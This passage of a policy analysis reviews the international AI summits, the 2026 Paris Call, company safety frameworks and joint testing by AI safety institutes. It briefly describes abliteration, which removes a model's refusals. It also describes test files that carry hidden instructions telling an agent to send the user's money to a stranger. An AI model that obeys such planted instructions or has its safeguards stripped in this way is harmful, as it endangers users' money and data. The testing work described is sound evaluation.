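The leaders met by video on 21 May. The EU and ten countries signed their declaration, the same group as in the Bletchley testing plan. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories supported cooperation among the public bodies that test and study AI. The resulting network of AI safety institutes began work that November. Germany and Italy had also signed the annex but, unlike France, left the network's work to the AI Office.

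Ministers from a wider group met in person the next day. Their statement was the most specific that governments have agreed on frontier AI at any of the summits. The dangers they listed included models that help with weapons and models that evade human oversight. They also planned to prepare proposals, in time for the summit in France, for shared risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The Chinese government had no part in the leaders' declaration, which is unsurprising because the leaders' group consisted of the US and governments close to it. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement, although its signatories were as varied as Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The Chinese government's reasons are unclear.

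The best-known result of Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: nine from the US, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, China and France. The Chinese company was Zhipu AI and the French one Mistral. Four more companies signed later, including Nvidia. Under the commitments, each company would:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before training where appropriate
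2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it could reduce them
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one
4. in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk below the threshold
5. assign responsibility for this inside the company, and tell the public how it was carrying out the commitments, apart from dangerous or commercially sensitive details

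Each company promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the summit in France.

The fourth promise is strong because it covers development as well as release. The second promise weakens it, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Home governments could offer input but had no veto. The ministers' plan for shared thresholds would have partly solved this by giving outsiders a common measure.

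European governments agreed to the Seoul texts without much visible debate. On the day the leaders met, ministers in Brussels gave final approval to the AI Act, which would soon give the EU firmer rules of its own. The Seoul texts were therefore useful to the EU mainly for what others agreed to do.

### Paris, February 2025

The French government renamed the event the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, describes this as a marked shift, with "action" largely meaning adopting AI. Macron invited India to co-chair and divided the agenda into five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was one topic under the trust theme. More than a thousand people came, including heads of state, company leaders and campaigners.

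The Commission adapted easily to the Paris summit's focus on action. According to the European Commission, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, went to Paris to present the code of practice for general-purpose models and the EU's AI factories, which give companies computing power. The AI Office coordinated two of her sessions. Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, said that earlier summits laid the groundwork for AI safety, that this one was "focused on action", and that this was exactly what Europe needed. Fifteen months earlier she had spoken mostly about incidents, alerts and binding rules.

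Investment announcements got much of the attention. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, mostly in data centres, and that von der Leyen announced an EU-wide initiative worth €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the EU-wide total, and the EU was to provide the rest. A host can make such announcements whatever the outcome of the diplomacy, because they require no agreement from other participants.

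The Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI covered access for poorer countries, open and trustworthy systems, competition, work, energy use and international cooperation. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but said little else about frontier risks. They did not agree on shared thresholds, although TVC News reported that governments and companies had intended to define them in Paris.

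The first list of signatories, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, includes the EU and all 27 of its member states, as well as China and India. This was the first summit text that every member state had signed. It helped that France was the host and could invite all its EU partners, most of which had not attended the Bletchley summit.

The US and the UK refused to sign, apparently because the US worried about too much regulation and the UK wanted firmer language on security. JD Vance, vice-president in a Trump administration then three weeks old, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that he argued excessive regulation could hold back investment without making anyone safer. A spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance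 and avoided "harder questions" about national security, DW reported.

Many people suspected that Starmer simply wanted to stay close to Washington. The British government denied this, telling Tech Monitor that the decision was about "our own national interest". Three days after the summit, ministers renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and made national security its main concern. That change fits the government's account at least partly, but it would have pleased Washington too, so it does not settle why Britain made the decision.

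In a closing speech after Vance had left, French president Macron favoured cutting red tape but said that people would reject AI they could not trust, and that rules were needed to create that trust. Soon afterwards, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue companies for harm caused by AI. Industry leaders and several politicians, including Vance, had criticised the proposal, so the timing alone does not prove that the summit led to its withdrawal.

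### How a host shapes the result

Paris is the clearest example of how a host can shape a summit, starting with the agenda. French officials chose the five themes long before other governments saw a draft statement, and governments that wanted to discuss thresholds had no session to finish that work. The Seoul plan lapsed without anyone having to vote against it, because France had other plans and no secretariat existed to put it back on the agenda.

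Hosts also influence a summit through whom they invite. Macron made India co-chair and invited governments from every region, which made it likely that much of the discussion would be about access, languages and jobs, the issues that countries without their own frontier developers tend to raise. The British, by contrast, had included China in the wider group that agreed on the declaration, then settled the testing plan with a smaller group that did not include it. Sunak therefore got both a declaration that China supported and a practical plan among governments that trusted each other, a combination no later host has managed.

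The host also writes the drafts. Other governments can ask for changes, but they start from the host's structure and wording, usually with little time. The French put "inclusive and sustainable" in the title and gave the environment a prominent place, which made some new objections likely. Tech Monitor quoted a representative of UKAI, a British trade body, who asked how to balance environmental responsibility against the industry's growing need for energy. A host can avoid such objections by writing a chair's statement, which nobody else has to sign. The British recorded the more ambitious ideas raised at Bletchley this way, though for the same reason no government was bound to take them further.

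As host, France could not make any country sign. A French draft with more on frontier safety might have suited the British better, but it would hardly have persuaded the Trump administration. So although France is mostly responsible for the missing work on thresholds, it is much less responsible for the United States not signing.

The EU itself gained only modestly from having a member state as host. The Council had more time to review the drafts than it had before Seoul, and the AI Office got a platform. But Macron set the agenda, which served French industrial and diplomatic ambitions at least as much as any shared European aim.

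### New Delhi, February 2026

India's government called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted to show what AI could do for poorer countries and to present India as speaking for them. The summit was by far the largest in the series, with a trade fair and big public crowds alongside the diplomatic meetings. Macron, Sánchez and the leaders of several other member states travelled to New Delhi, as did Altman and Amodei.

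Signatories of the declaration committed to seven broad themes, including wider access to computing power and data, skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. Under the theme of secure and trusted AI, they called for a better understanding of security issues, supported voluntary measures led by industry, and welcomed a shared online collection of tools and good practice. The declaration contained no warning of catastrophic harm like the one at Bletchley and no thresholds like those planned in Seoul.

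In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and settings. Such testing has some value for safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. But the commitments had no equivalent of the Seoul promise to halt a model that was too dangerous.

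The US signed this time, together with China and the UK. The declaration relied on voluntary measures and required no new oversight, so it was easy to sign even for a government opposed to global governance of AI. The US had probably not become more open to international rules, since Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected such governance.

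European governments made little visible effort to change this. The EU and most member states endorsed the declaration, and there was little time to add anything between the final text and the summit. European governments had spent the previous year arguing at home about simpler rules and European computing power, so India's emphasis on adoption suited many of them.

### Did the wider agenda dilute safety?

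Many researchers and campaigners think the series lost its purpose after Seoul. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that leaders in Paris should have responded to the scientific report published the month before, and turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results. It also called for capability levels that would trigger further audits, and for a deadline for binding international law. None of this happened in Paris or in New Delhi.

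Defenders of the wider agenda reply that a small group of countries cannot make rules for a technology used everywhere. The number of countries signing the main text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and more than 80 in New Delhi. China signed the Paris and New Delhi texts after not signing Seoul's. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America also have good reason to care about jobs and access to AI, and they are unlikely to keep coming to meetings where a few rich countries discuss the risks of their own companies' products.

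The reply is right about legitimacy but exaggerates the conflict between safety and participation. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, when safety was still the main subject. Fewer countries attended Bletchley mainly because Britain invited fewer. The US and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophe.

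The harder choice is between broad participation and specific promises. Governments with very different interests can agree that a risk exists much more easily than they can agree on a threshold, a test or a deadline. In Seoul, ministers accepted a plan for thresholds, but China did not sign, and the plan did not reappear in Paris. On this evidence, the critics are right that safety lost ground, though widening the agenda was only one cause. After the change of government in Washington, any host would have found it very hard to secure agreement on shared thresholds.

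The political mood also changes faster than the summit series can. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford wrote in February 2025 that "the vibes have shifted" and would shift again, which they did after the incidents of summer 2026. By then the New Delhi summit was over and the next one was almost a year away, so Europeans who wanted to act on safety did so outside the series.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

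The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security did not come from one of the AI summits, although it came from a meeting that Macron hosted in Paris. He called the meeting as part of an initiative named Global Tech Thinkers, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), and held it on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on global problems. Several leaders, including Stubb, joined only by video, as Teige reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026).

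Its signatories cite the Seoul company commitments as part of the groundwork, alongside work in the G7 and the UN. They do not mention Bletchley, New Delhi or even Macron's own 2025 summit, and they assign no task to Geneva.

The list of signatories has changed since the first day. The Canadian Prime Minister's version had six governments, while the one Government.nl published on 10 November has nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, none of which is an EU member state. The UK signed even though it had turned down Macron's previous text for avoiding the hard questions about security. The Dutch list omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies instead of ten. Four research and civil society organisations also backed the Call, including Bengio's LawZero and the French group SaferAI.

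Besides the plans for common evaluation, the Call contains several promises that no summit declaration has included. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Including those stages matters because the incidents of the summer involved models under test, not products on sale. Governments commit to secure channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of losing their jobs or being sued. They also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The Commission had withdrawn its own proposal on this subject after the 2025 summit.

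Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. Abliteration, for example, alters a model's internal parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Anyone with the technical skill can do this to an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. The companies promise no particular remedy and say that the benefits of such models should be preserved. Firmer language would have been surprising, since the signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face, which both depend on open-weight models.

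In the third part of the Call, on warnings, governments and companies agree to share information on serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, and to build on existing cybersecurity alert systems. This is close to what von der Leyen asked for at Bletchley. But they do not create a new body, and only see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Much of the text is hedged in this way. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only as far as this is consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that objected to a test could cite any of these conditions. The Call is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in that no company promises to stop developing a model when it reaches a given level of danger. Google and Meta, which did not join the Call according to Stanciuc, are still bound, at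 least politically, by their Seoul commitments.

The Call therefore adds to the Seoul commitments without replacing them. Its main advantage is that governments and developers both signed it, so each can hold the other to it. However, nobody has a duty to check whether the signatories keep their promises, which is its main weakness. The summits could do this through a regular agenda item for reviewing earlier promises, but they have never had one.

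### Geneva, the United Arab Emirates and the case for a secretariat

Switzerland hosts the next summit in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, so no EU member state will set the agenda before 2029. Switzerland is still a convenient host for Europeans. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's AI convention, it is home to many UN bodies, and its officials are used to meetings that include both Americans and Chinese. That experience may also make them cautious about any draft that either the United States or China would refuse to sign.

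The Swiss also have to show what a summit can add to the UN's talks. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states, and will hold the second in New York in May 2027. The second meeting is only weeks before the Swiss summit. If every government can already discuss access and development at the UN, there is less reason to make the summit equally broad, and a narrower focus on frontier AI might make it more useful.

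Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, want to change how the series works. Bengio is one of the fourteen authors. Their briefing of July 2026 updates a memo from before the Paris summit. They acknowledge that participation has grown but argue that the series still has informal rules, agendas driven by the host and a makeshift secretariat, all of which limit its long-term effect. They propose four changes:

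- two tracks of participation, so that the large public event does not displace steady work on frontier AI
- a more durable secretariat
- coordination of the agenda from one summit to the next
- technical meetings that complement the summits

The plan for shared thresholds shows what such changes could achieve. A secretariat would have had a record of the Seoul ministers' promise. Its staff could have gathered proposals from the safety institutes in autumn 2024, put them to a technical meeting and sent the result to the French hosts. Macron could still have declined to adopt the proposals, but he would have had to do so openly. The staff could also publish each company's commitments with dates, and ask before every summit which ones the company had met.

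It is unclear who would be admitted to the smaller of the two tracks. In the earlier small groups at Bletchley and Seoul, the EU, France, Germany and Italy had seats, but the other 24 member states did not. If the smaller track followed that pattern, Finland and the Netherlands, the two most consistent supporters of international safety work in 2026, would depend on the EU to speak for them. Whether China was included would matter even more, because the track would largely repeat the safety institutes' existing work without China, but governments would probably share less about dangerous capabilities if China took part.

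Any reform also needs the consent of future hosts, who would lose some of what makes hosting attractive. Modi and Macron both put a great deal of money and political effort into events designed around their own priorities, and neither would have welcomed an agenda inherited from someone else. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to pay for a permanent secretariat. A secretariat might therefore have to start with a few willing governments, perhaps Switzerland, Canada and some EU member states, and with a modest task such as keeping the list of past promises.

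The Swiss could try part of this without anyone's permission. They could set aside a closed session on frontier AI in Geneva, invite the safety institutes to report to it, and agree with the Emirati government on one or two items to carry over to 2028. EU leaders could ask for this at the discussion Costa has planned for February, four months before the summit opens.

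## Have the summits changed what companies and governments do?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, their written policies for dangerous models, before the Paris summit in February 2025. This is the easiest promise of the AI summits to check. Governments mostly made vaguer promises to cooperate, so judging their record takes more interpretation.

### Did the companies publish?

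Three of the sixteen original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had released detailed safety policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of such policies. By September 2024 only four companies had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024).

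The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked all sixteen companies after the deadline. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully met them. Meta had published a framework the week before the summit, so the group was judging what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed. A more lenient reviewer might have passed a few more companies.

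Twenty companies have now signed, and twelve of them have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six include all three Chinese signatories and the only one from the EU, Mistral, which still had no full framework in the summer of 2026. The other two signatories are IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on people's own devices.

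### What the frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, the French group that later backed the Paris Call. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers scored first, and two others checked the results for consistency. Totals ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

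The scores look worse than they are because the researchers compared a very young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. A better comparison is with the 54% a company would score if it copied its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion. The typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing any new practices. Companies also fell short on important criteria. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although the Seoul signatories had promised to say when a risk would be intolerable. Almost none had a process for finding dangers not already on its list.

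Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they could not tell whether companies follow them. They also gave credit for any commitment, however badly designed. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

The strongest promise companies made at Seoul was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition), nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. So fewer than half of the twenty signatories had written down when they would stop developing a model.

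Some of those promises have since become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The other four companies that METR had counted, G42, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA, are not among the labs most likely to reach such a threshold first.

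For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table covers the seven of these companies that signed the Seoul commitments and compares their grades for safety frameworks with their SaferAI scores.

| Company | Published a framework? | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade for safety frameworks, 2026 |
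|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No | Not scored | D- |
| Mistral | No | Not scored | F |

The two groups rank the companies in nearly the same order, which is reassuring because both relied heavily on judgement. But the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers are well known for their worries about advanced AI. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, though it is unlikely to have done so for companies that had published no framework.

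Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework, since Meta has also released open-weight models and has published one.

### The testing institutes

Governments have created AI safety institutes, which are more durable than most of the summit texts. The UK and the US announced theirs around the Bletchley summit, Japan followed within months, and France set up its own, INESIA, days before hosting the Paris summit. In November 2024, ten members launched an international network in San Francisco. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) explicitly builds on the statement of intent signed in Seoul.

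The network has published three joint testing exercises, released in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the third, the members tested AI agents, and the AI Office took a larger part than before. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore's institute, and one on cyberattacks, led by Britain's.

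In the fraud and leaks strand, the testers gave two models the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A model passed if it refused a harmful task or completed a harmless one without falling into the trap. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average, and the smaller one about 23%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation rather than action, the best results were around 99%.

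These failure rates don't measure AI safety in general, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and sometimes if it couldn't work the tools. The testers ran each combination once, with simulated tools, and a few agents detected the simulation. Seah and colleagues say the aim was to learn how to test agents, and the exercise did produce a useful finding about automated marking. When other AI models marked the results, they disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases and were usually more lenient, so an institute that automated its marking to save money would make models look safer than they are.

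The AI Office, the British institute and Australia ran the cyberattack tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). France supplied fraud tasks and ran its own variation of the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes what each member did across the three exercises and finds that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. It uses the AI Office as its example of a member that ran tests that others had designed, while Kenya designed tasks that others ran. The evidence comes from published reports, which may leave out some work. Still, for a regulator that will have to judge companies' own tests, practice at designing tests matters at least as much as practice at running someone else's.

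None of this is the testing that governments planned at Bletchley, in which outsiders would examine new models before release. In the third joint exercise, the testers did not name the models, so no company had to answer for a bad result. The United States took no part in that exercise, though it remains a member of the network. The British and American institutes did test some Anthropic and OpenAI models before release in 2024, but under their own agreements with the companies.

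In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their names that year. Ministers now stress public trust and adoption, and the new name probably makes membership easier for the Trump administration. The network's technical work has changed less. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on good practice, which is meant for independent evaluators. It plans more on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA contributed a paper on what to test first when money and time are short.

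But joint testing has slowed. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still counted only three published exercises. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a further bilateral test of agents by Korea and Singapore.

### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, has appeared regularly. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit and the first full report before Paris. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025, and the second full report came out in February 2026, just before New Delhi.

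Around a hundred researchers contribute to the report. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate one member of an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, and the writers then decide what to change. This differs from the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government can't block a finding about AI that it dislikes, but it also has less of a stake in the report and can ignore it more easily.

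The reports also track the companies' promises to some extent. The November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), notes that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them that year, and that many of the measures were voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the "if-then" commitments at the centre of most frameworks, which require a company to take a specified action if a model reaches a specified level of capability. This tracking is the closest the series comes to official monitoring, though it does not check each company against its promises.

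There is little evidence that policymakers used the report. The clearest case is probably in California, where the governor appointed an expert group that cited it in 2025, and state legislators then drew on the group's advice. In Europe the main link is Bengio, who also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. It is hard to name a government decision that would have been different without the report, but that may be too strict a test for a scientific summary, whose main use is to spare officials an argument about basic facts.

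### From Seoul into law

By 2025 the EU and California had written safety frameworks into their rules. The EU's code of practice requires signatories with the most capable models to have one, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish one. The table compares their clauses with the Seoul promises.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
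|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one before the Paris summit | Give one to the AI Office | Write it, follow it and publish it online |
| Thresholds | Set the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | Describe the thresholds used to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe |
| When the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
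| If the company breaks its word | No penalty | The AI Act's own duties and fines still apply | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under all three, a company writes a framework, sets its own thresholds and links them to decisions about its models. The EU drafters added the most. The word "measurable" rules out some of the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised, and the requirement for a tier above the model's present level makes a company think ahead. SB 53 has looser requirements for content and imposes no general duty to stop, but it makes a company liable for breaking its own published policy. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

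Similar clauses do not prove that one text caused another. The AI Act already obliged providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and ministers gave it final approval on the day the Seoul summit opened. California legislators had introduced an earlier bill requiring written safety protocols in February 2024, three months before Seoul, though the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers in both places could also have copied the idea directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Seoul probably gave them evidence that the industry accepted the idea, since a company that has publicly promised a framework can hardly call a law requiring one unreasonable.

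### Would it have happened anyway?

For the most part, the three leading labs had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and these inspired the drafters of the Seoul commitments, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Anthropic's first version dates from September 2023, as METR's *Published company policies* shows. But that was six weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the British government was asking leading companies to publish their safety policies in time for it. A policy that predates Seoul may therefore have been partly a response to the summits.

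The evidence for an effect is better among the other companies. Only four had frameworks in September 2024. Several more, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, just as the deadline expired. The deadline is the most likely reason for that timing, since the AI Act's duties for model providers did not begin until August and the code was still a draft.

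Among Chinese companies, however, signing seems to have made no visible difference. Three signed at or after the Seoul summit and two important ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not, but none of the five has published a framework. This may be because Chinese companies look to their own regulators, and nobody in China was going to hold them to a promise made to the British and Korean governments. Five companies are too few to show much, but they suggest that summit deadlines mainly influence companies that already face pressure from staff, customers, journalists or future laws.

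Another possible comparison is with the voluntary AI commitments that American companies made to the White House in 2023, outside the summits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores their public conduct from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, and attributes part of the uncertainty to the lack of any monitoring mechanism. The leading labs scored well there too, although no international summit was involved. But these scores cover different promises on a different scale, so they can't show how much Seoul added.

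Nobody has assembled the evidence needed for a proper test of the summits' effects. Researchers would need to compare companies of similar size and ability, some of which governments had asked to sign and some not, using dated drafts that show when each began work on its framework. They would also have to separate the effect of the Paris deadline from that of approaching European and Californian law, ideally by interviewing the people who wrote the policies. For governments, they would need to compare plans and budgets for testing institutes from before the summit invitations went out. Even then, the sample would be small, and the West would provide almost no control group because hardly any frontier developer outside China refused to sign.

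Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office would probably exist without the summits, since Britain had set up a frontier AI taskforce months before Bletchley and the EU needed an office to enforce the AI Act. The international network of institutes, however, grew directly out of a text that leaders signed in Seoul, and no other process was about to create it. I am most confident that the summits led to the network and the scientific report, less confident that they spread frameworks beyond the three leading labs, and much less confident that they affected the content of European and American law.

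### Do voluntary promises delay laws or prepare them?

Critics argue that voluntary promises let companies get credit for acting responsibly while governments put off legislation. The Midas Project warned in 2025 that companies were gaining a good reputation from such promises without keeping them. Axios similarly concluded from the 2026 index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The critics' best example is Britain, which hosted the first summit. Its government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

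Defenders reply that promises help a new field learn what a law could sensibly require. In their first memo on the summit series, in 2025, Velasco and colleagues counted the Seoul commitments and the scientific report among its early achievements. They credited the series' format, regular schedule and ability to get concrete commitments from governments and industry. On this view, the frameworks gave legislators tested wording to draw on and gave companies time to hire people who could put it into practice.

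The defenders' view fits the record better in Europe and California, where binding rules arrived within about a year of Seoul and used the same basic device. There is no sign that the commitments slowed either of them. Britain's delay is weak evidence that the commitments held back regulation, because it has other plausible causes, including a wish to stay close to Washington. But the critics are right that companies can weaken promises that nobody enforces. The leading companies weakened their pledges to pause, the most valuable part of the Seoul commitments, just as their models were becoming more dangerous.

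Legal deadlines had their own noticeable effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached. The fuller frameworks were not necessarily stricter, and some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

SB 53 may make this worse in one respect, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. Writing "we may consider pausing" is legally much safer than writing "we will pause". The EU's code has less of this problem because it sets minimum requirements for a framework's contents.

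## What does Europe do in the UN, the G7, the OECD and talks on military AI?

The AI summits have no permanent staff and cannot make law. European governments also work on AI in older organisations, some of which have permanent staff, the power to make law, or both. The EU itself has no vote in any of them. This matters a good deal at the UN General Assembly, which often votes, but much less in the G7 and the OECD, which work by consensus.

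### Speaking at the UN without a vote

Only states can be members of the UN, so the EU is an observer. In May 2011 the General Assembly passed Resolution 65/276, which gave the EU more rights than observers usually have. A first attempt had failed in 2010, partly because Caribbean and African governments objected to favouring one regional organisation. EU representatives may speak early in a debate, take part in the leaders' general debate each September, circulate documents and reply to criticism. They may also present proposals that the 27 member states have agreed on, but the Assembly votes on these only if a state asks it to. The EU cannot vote, co-sponsor a resolution or put forward candidates.

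A national government therefore has to act for the EU whenever one of its positions comes to a vote. Member states have been well placed to do this on AI. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the two new UN bodies for AI. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, gave the EU's speech at the launch of one of them, the Global Dialogue (European Union, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, 2025). The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired its first session (United Nations, 2026). But a chair has to be impartial, and the 27 member states together have only 14% of the votes in the General Assembly.

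Speeches "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States" also need the agreement of all 27 governments. That gives them some weight but tends to make them general.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 with Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research on non-military AI and do not prescribe policy. Governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they cannot adopt rules there.

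EU diplomats focused mostly on the panel's independence and speed. In the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) of 19 June, they asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest, since many members have ties to technology companies or AI labs. They also asked whether it could publish rapid assessments between its annual reports, and suggested nine topics, including cybersecurity, children and malicious use by non-state actors. The panel's first thematic brief, published that September, was in the quick format the EU wanted, but it covered loss of control, which was not one of the nine topics.

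The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Viola warned of a race to the bottom and said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of sharing information quickly and preparing across borders. Viola also spent much of the speech on European data centres and the benefits of adopting AI. Viola did not ask for a treaty, a new institution or an incident-reporting system, and said that success would mean more clarity about the opportunities and challenges, and participants willing to keep working together.

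That was a low bar, and the meeting probably cleared it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service has higher figures in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, with more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. The only outcome document was a summary by the two chairs, which commits nobody. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs saw emerging agreement on four points:

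- AI can help development, if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these is about dangerous capabilities in frontier models, although one of the four main sessions dealt with safe and secure AI. The omission may reflect governments' priorities. Brookings reports that in the preparatory consultations, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel's figures on computing power help explain why. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about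 10% for everyone else, including Europe. Governments with hardly any computing power have more immediate worries than the behaviour of models they cannot build. European diplomats who want the UN to work on frontier risks will probably have to offer help with access to AI in return.

The panel's report was more useful to them. IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings, summarised it as a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months.

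### How Washington and Beijing responded

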